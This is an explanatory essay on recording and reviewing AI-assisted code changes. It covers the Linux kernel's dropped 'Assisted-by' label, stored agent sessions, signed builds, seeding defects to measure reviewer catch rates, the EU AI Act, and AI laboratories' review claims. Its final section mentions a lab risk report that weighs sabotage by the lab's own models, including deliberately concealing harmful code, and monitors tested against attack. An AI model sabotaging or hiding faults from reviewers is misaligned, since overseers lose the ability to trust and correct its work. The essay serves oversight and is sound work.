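Each approval also has to refer to an exact version of the code. Voss, in *The Merge Is the Signature*, cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Developers were more likely to add further edits after those approvals than after commented ones, so some approvals applied to code the reviewer had never seen. Voss adds that a careful review, a hurried click and an automatic merge can all look the same in a project's history, and recommends permanently marking automatic merges as automatic.

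### The Linux kernel's label

The simplest provenance record is a label on the change. The Linux kernel project introduced one in early 2026 and dropped it in the autumn. Under the original rule in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors who had used AI added an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version.

In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, because he thought the model names gave AI companies free advertising and provided little useful information. A reply argued that keeping the names would let developers find the affected changes if a court ruled against a model's maker on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to some kind of security fault. The kernel project adopted the shorter line. A company can keep the model version in its private records,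 where advertising isn't a concern, and being able to trace security faults is enough to justify the small effort.

Kernel maintainers disagreed about whether the label was useful. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that it was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel, according to a mailing-list message that quotes him. Hildenbrand (2026) replied to Brauner's proposal that he couldn't tell from the label how a contributor had used an AI system, or from a missing label whether they had used one. At least one maintainer was deleting the labels before adding patches to the kernel, according to a message sent with the proposal.

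In October, a meeting of about 30 leading kernel developers agreed to drop the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the label appeared on only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. With so few labels, a missing one was weak evidence that a change had been made without AI. If half of all changes had involved AI, 44% of the unlabelled ones would have too. By early November, the label was gone from the Linux kernel documentation.

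The developer Laurent Pinchart objected that a rule tells contributors what a project expects even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Rahman and colleagues cite some evidence for Pinchart's view, an analysis that found explicit AI policies were associated with more disclosure of AI use and fuller review discussions. However, projects that adopt such policies may differ from others in many ways.

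The kernel has kept its broader guidance on disclosure, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. Under it, contributors should disclose which tools they used, which parts of the change those tools affected and how they tested the result. They should include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code, and otherwise a summary of the session. Torvalds gave this kind of account in the description of one of his own patch series, stating that Claude Code produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. A reviewer can learn from this that the same tool wrote and reviewed the code, which an "Assisted-by" label would not have shown.

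### Stored sessions and signed builds

A stored agent session contains the full exchange between the engineer and the agent, including the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. A signed build record covers a later step, when the build server turns the source code into a finished program. The server computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs a statement linking it to the exact source version. An auditor can use this statement to confirm that the program on the live servers came from the code that reviewers approved. SLSA, an industry specification, defines a common format for such statements.

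| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit label | The submitter declared AI help | How they used it, and whether anyone checked the result |
| Stored agent session | What the agent received, did and wrote | Whether its stated reasons drove its choices, and whether anyone read them |
| Signed build record | Which source version and build system produced the program | Who wrote the source, and whether anyone understood it |
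| Reviewer's statement | What the reviewer claims to have checked | Whether the claim is true |

A team can keep all of these records and still be unable to explain a change. Even if the session shows that the agent read the web server's 25-second limit before choosing the settings, that doesn't prove it chose them because of the limit.

Even an excellent archive can't replace someone who understands the code. The Linux kernel has a public history of its changes and the discussions about them, but in October Torvalds received a bug report about code he found too obscure to follow. According to Linux Stans, he used AI tools to make sense of it, and a test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. Like Torvalds, an auditor of an opaque change may have to study and run the code to explain it.

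Storage is cheap, even for a large company. If a session takes up two megabytes of text, the shop's 124 weekly changes need about 13 gigabytes a year, and a company that merges 30,000 changes a day would need about 22 terabytes.

Privacy is a bigger problem. An agent that investigates a failed payment may read customers' names and addresses from a log, or a password from a settings file, and the transcript preserves them. It also preserves the engineer's wrong guesses and remarks about colleagues, which a manager could later use against the engineer. A team should remove passwords from transcripts automatically, restrict who can open them and delete them after a fixed period, but keep the short record for as long as the code runs. Deleting a transcript loses some evidence, so the short record should already contain anything important from it.

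### Planting defects to measure the catch rate

A record shows what reviewers say they checked. To measure how many defects they catch, a team can plant some, known as seeded defects, and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose the team plants 20 harmless defects in changes under review, and the reviewers find eight of them, along with 12 real defects.

```
catch rate           =  8 / 20    =  40%
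real defects         =  12 / 0.40 =  30
real defects missed  =  30 - 12   =  18
```

The second line assumes that the seeds were as hard to find as the real defects. If reviewers caught 40% of the seeds but only 20% of the real defects, there were 60 real defects, and the reviewers missed 48 of them.

Twenty seeds also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 64%. At a true rate of 19%, reviewers would find eight or more of the 20 seeds only about 2.5% of the time, and at 64% they would find eight or fewer equally rarely. Dividing the 12 real defects found by these two rates gives a total of about 19 to 63 defects. The actual uncertainty is larger because the number of real defects that reviewers found also depends on chance.

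More seeds narrow the range. If reviewers found 40 of 100, the interval would be about 30% to 50%. But the shop reviews only about 50 changes a week, and too many seeds would make the work artificial. At two a week, 20 seeds take ten weeks and 100 take almost a year. The shop should be careful when comparing one round with the next. If the catch rate rose from eight of 20 to 12 of 20 after a process change, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

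To make the seeds realistic, the team can recreate faults from its own history, such as the missing payment check in the warehouse change. Faults that reached customers are a biased sample, because reviewers missed every one of them. A fairer set also includes faults that reviewers caught, ideally in proportion to how often each kind occurs, which the team can only estimate. The team should also count objections to sound changes, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every seed.

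Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, also described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), similarly planted dangerous commands. Its 13.6% refusal rate has a statistical uncertainty of only about ±2 percentage points, but it isn't a catch rate for code review. The shop would learn more about its own reviewers from 20 seeds in its own code.

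### Running the test fairly and removing the seeds

Reviewers should know in advance that the team plants defects, though not when or where. In 2021, Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions to the Linux kernel from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately flawed patches without the maintainers' consent. A company has more authority over its employees than a university has over volunteers, but secret tests could still damage the trust reviewers need to admit they don't understand something.

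Announcing the tests probably makes reviewers more alert, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it was before the programme, and the increase may last only as long as the programme does. This is a minor drawback, because extra alertness is useful in itself.

The team should report one catch rate for the whole group and keep it out of pay and promotion decisions. Individual scores would mostly reflect luck. A reviewer who catches 40% of defects will miss all five of their seeded defects about 8% of the time, so among 15 equally good reviewers, about one will score zero.

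A seeded defect must never reach customers. The safest method is to put seeds only in copies of changes and have the team's tools block those copies from being merged. When a reviewer approves or rejects a copy, the tool reveals the seed and sends the real change for ordinary review. Two people should keep the list of seeds and confirm at the end that none remains in the shared code. At 20 minutes each, reviewing seeded copies of 20 standard changes takes six hours and 40 minutes.

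### Weaker signals of review quality

The review tool already records approval times and the share of silent approvals, and the team can use them to decide where to look. For example, if the share of silent approvals on payment changes doubles in a month, the team should ask those reviewers what they checked. These numbers make poor targets because reviewers can meet them without reviewing more carefully, by writing "looks fine" or leaving the page open for ten minutes.

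Anthropic's Claude Code team monitors several such numbers, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026). The team counts human approvals and comments for each pull request and measures how long changes wait for a person. It also tracks revert and incident rates, reasoning that a rise would mean it had only moved work from review to repair. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

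These measurements suit the team's aim of using less human time without increasing the number of visible failures but, like any revert count, they miss faults nobody has noticed yet.

### Who answers for a change

Under the Linux kernel's rules, the human submitter is fully responsible for a contribution and must review all AI-generated code in it. The submitter must also add a "Signed-off-by" line, which AI agents may not add. By adding it, the submitter certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. The duty to understand the code comes from the kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, which let maintainers reject a contribution without detailed review if its submitter can't defend it.

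Because unverified reports already waste much of maintainers' time, the kernel's instructions for AI bug fixes also require the report to say clearly if the fix wasn't built or tested, or if no test could reproduce the bug.

Voss would instead name the approver as the person responsible when the change fails. That might discourage careless approvals, but it also lets submitters pass on the risk of code they haven't studied. It is fairer to hold the submitter responsible for the change and each reviewer responsible for the truth of what they said they had checked. In the sample record, the refunds engineer is responsible for the statement about refunds, and the submitter is responsible for releasing the change with one point unverified.

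These are internal rules. The company is responsible to its customers for what its software does, and a customer who paid four times is owed a refund whether a person or an AI system wrote the settings. An AI system can't take on any of this responsibility because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, "Human oversight", applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for loans. It doesn't require people to review AI-written code. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone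 acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

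A general coding agent that edits a shop's payment settings isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If engineers use one to write software that ranks job applicants, Article 14 applies to that software, as it would if people had written every line. A company could come under the high-risk rules by accident, because the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. An AI tool that graded individual reviewers on the seeds they missed could qualify, which is another reason to report only the group's catch rate.

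### What AI laboratories claim about their own reviews

AI laboratories have more at stake than the shop because they use code written by their models to train and monitor later models. A fault in a monitoring program could hide faults in the model it is meant to monitor.

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports from that edition that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. The company also says its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

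The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also considers sabotage by the company's own models, which could include deliberately concealing a harmful change. Part of its argument is based on experience with earlier models and on assessments of new ones before deployment. That evidence concerns how a model is likely to behave, not whether reviewers would notice a fault in its code. A laboratory could test the latter by deliberately adding defects to code and checking whether reviewers find them.

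Two later documents show how such claims can change. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against attack, not the full system. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

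Anthropic's public position on human approval also changed during the year. In March, when it launched an AI reviewer, the company said approving a pull request was "still a human call", as ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported. It also said the share of its own pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54% with the tool. By October, the Claude Code team required no human approval for low-risk changes, one approval for medium-risk changes and two for high-risk changes. A classifier assigns the risk level, and a second one can flag a change for human review even when its risk level doesn't require it. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, so many changes could go live without an independent human reader.

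In November, Anthropic began offering customers a similar service, which can approve routine changes if a team's policy allows it. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that the company warns the service may miss bugs and security holes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it without letting it approve anything.

The approval policy covers Claude Code, a commercial product, so it doesn't show how people review the code that trains or monitors Anthropic's models. The volume of changes limits what that review can involve. @IT reports that changes to the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. If people spent one minute on each change at the September rate, review would take more than 500 hours a day.

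Outsiders have little to check these claims against. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a trust Anthropic set up to help govern the company can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so for the August edition. A laboratory could make its claims easier to assess by publishing how many defects it seeded in training and monitoring code and what share were caught. At more than 30,000 changes a day, it could seed 100 defects in one day by altering only about one change in 300, provided enough of those changes went to human reviewers.
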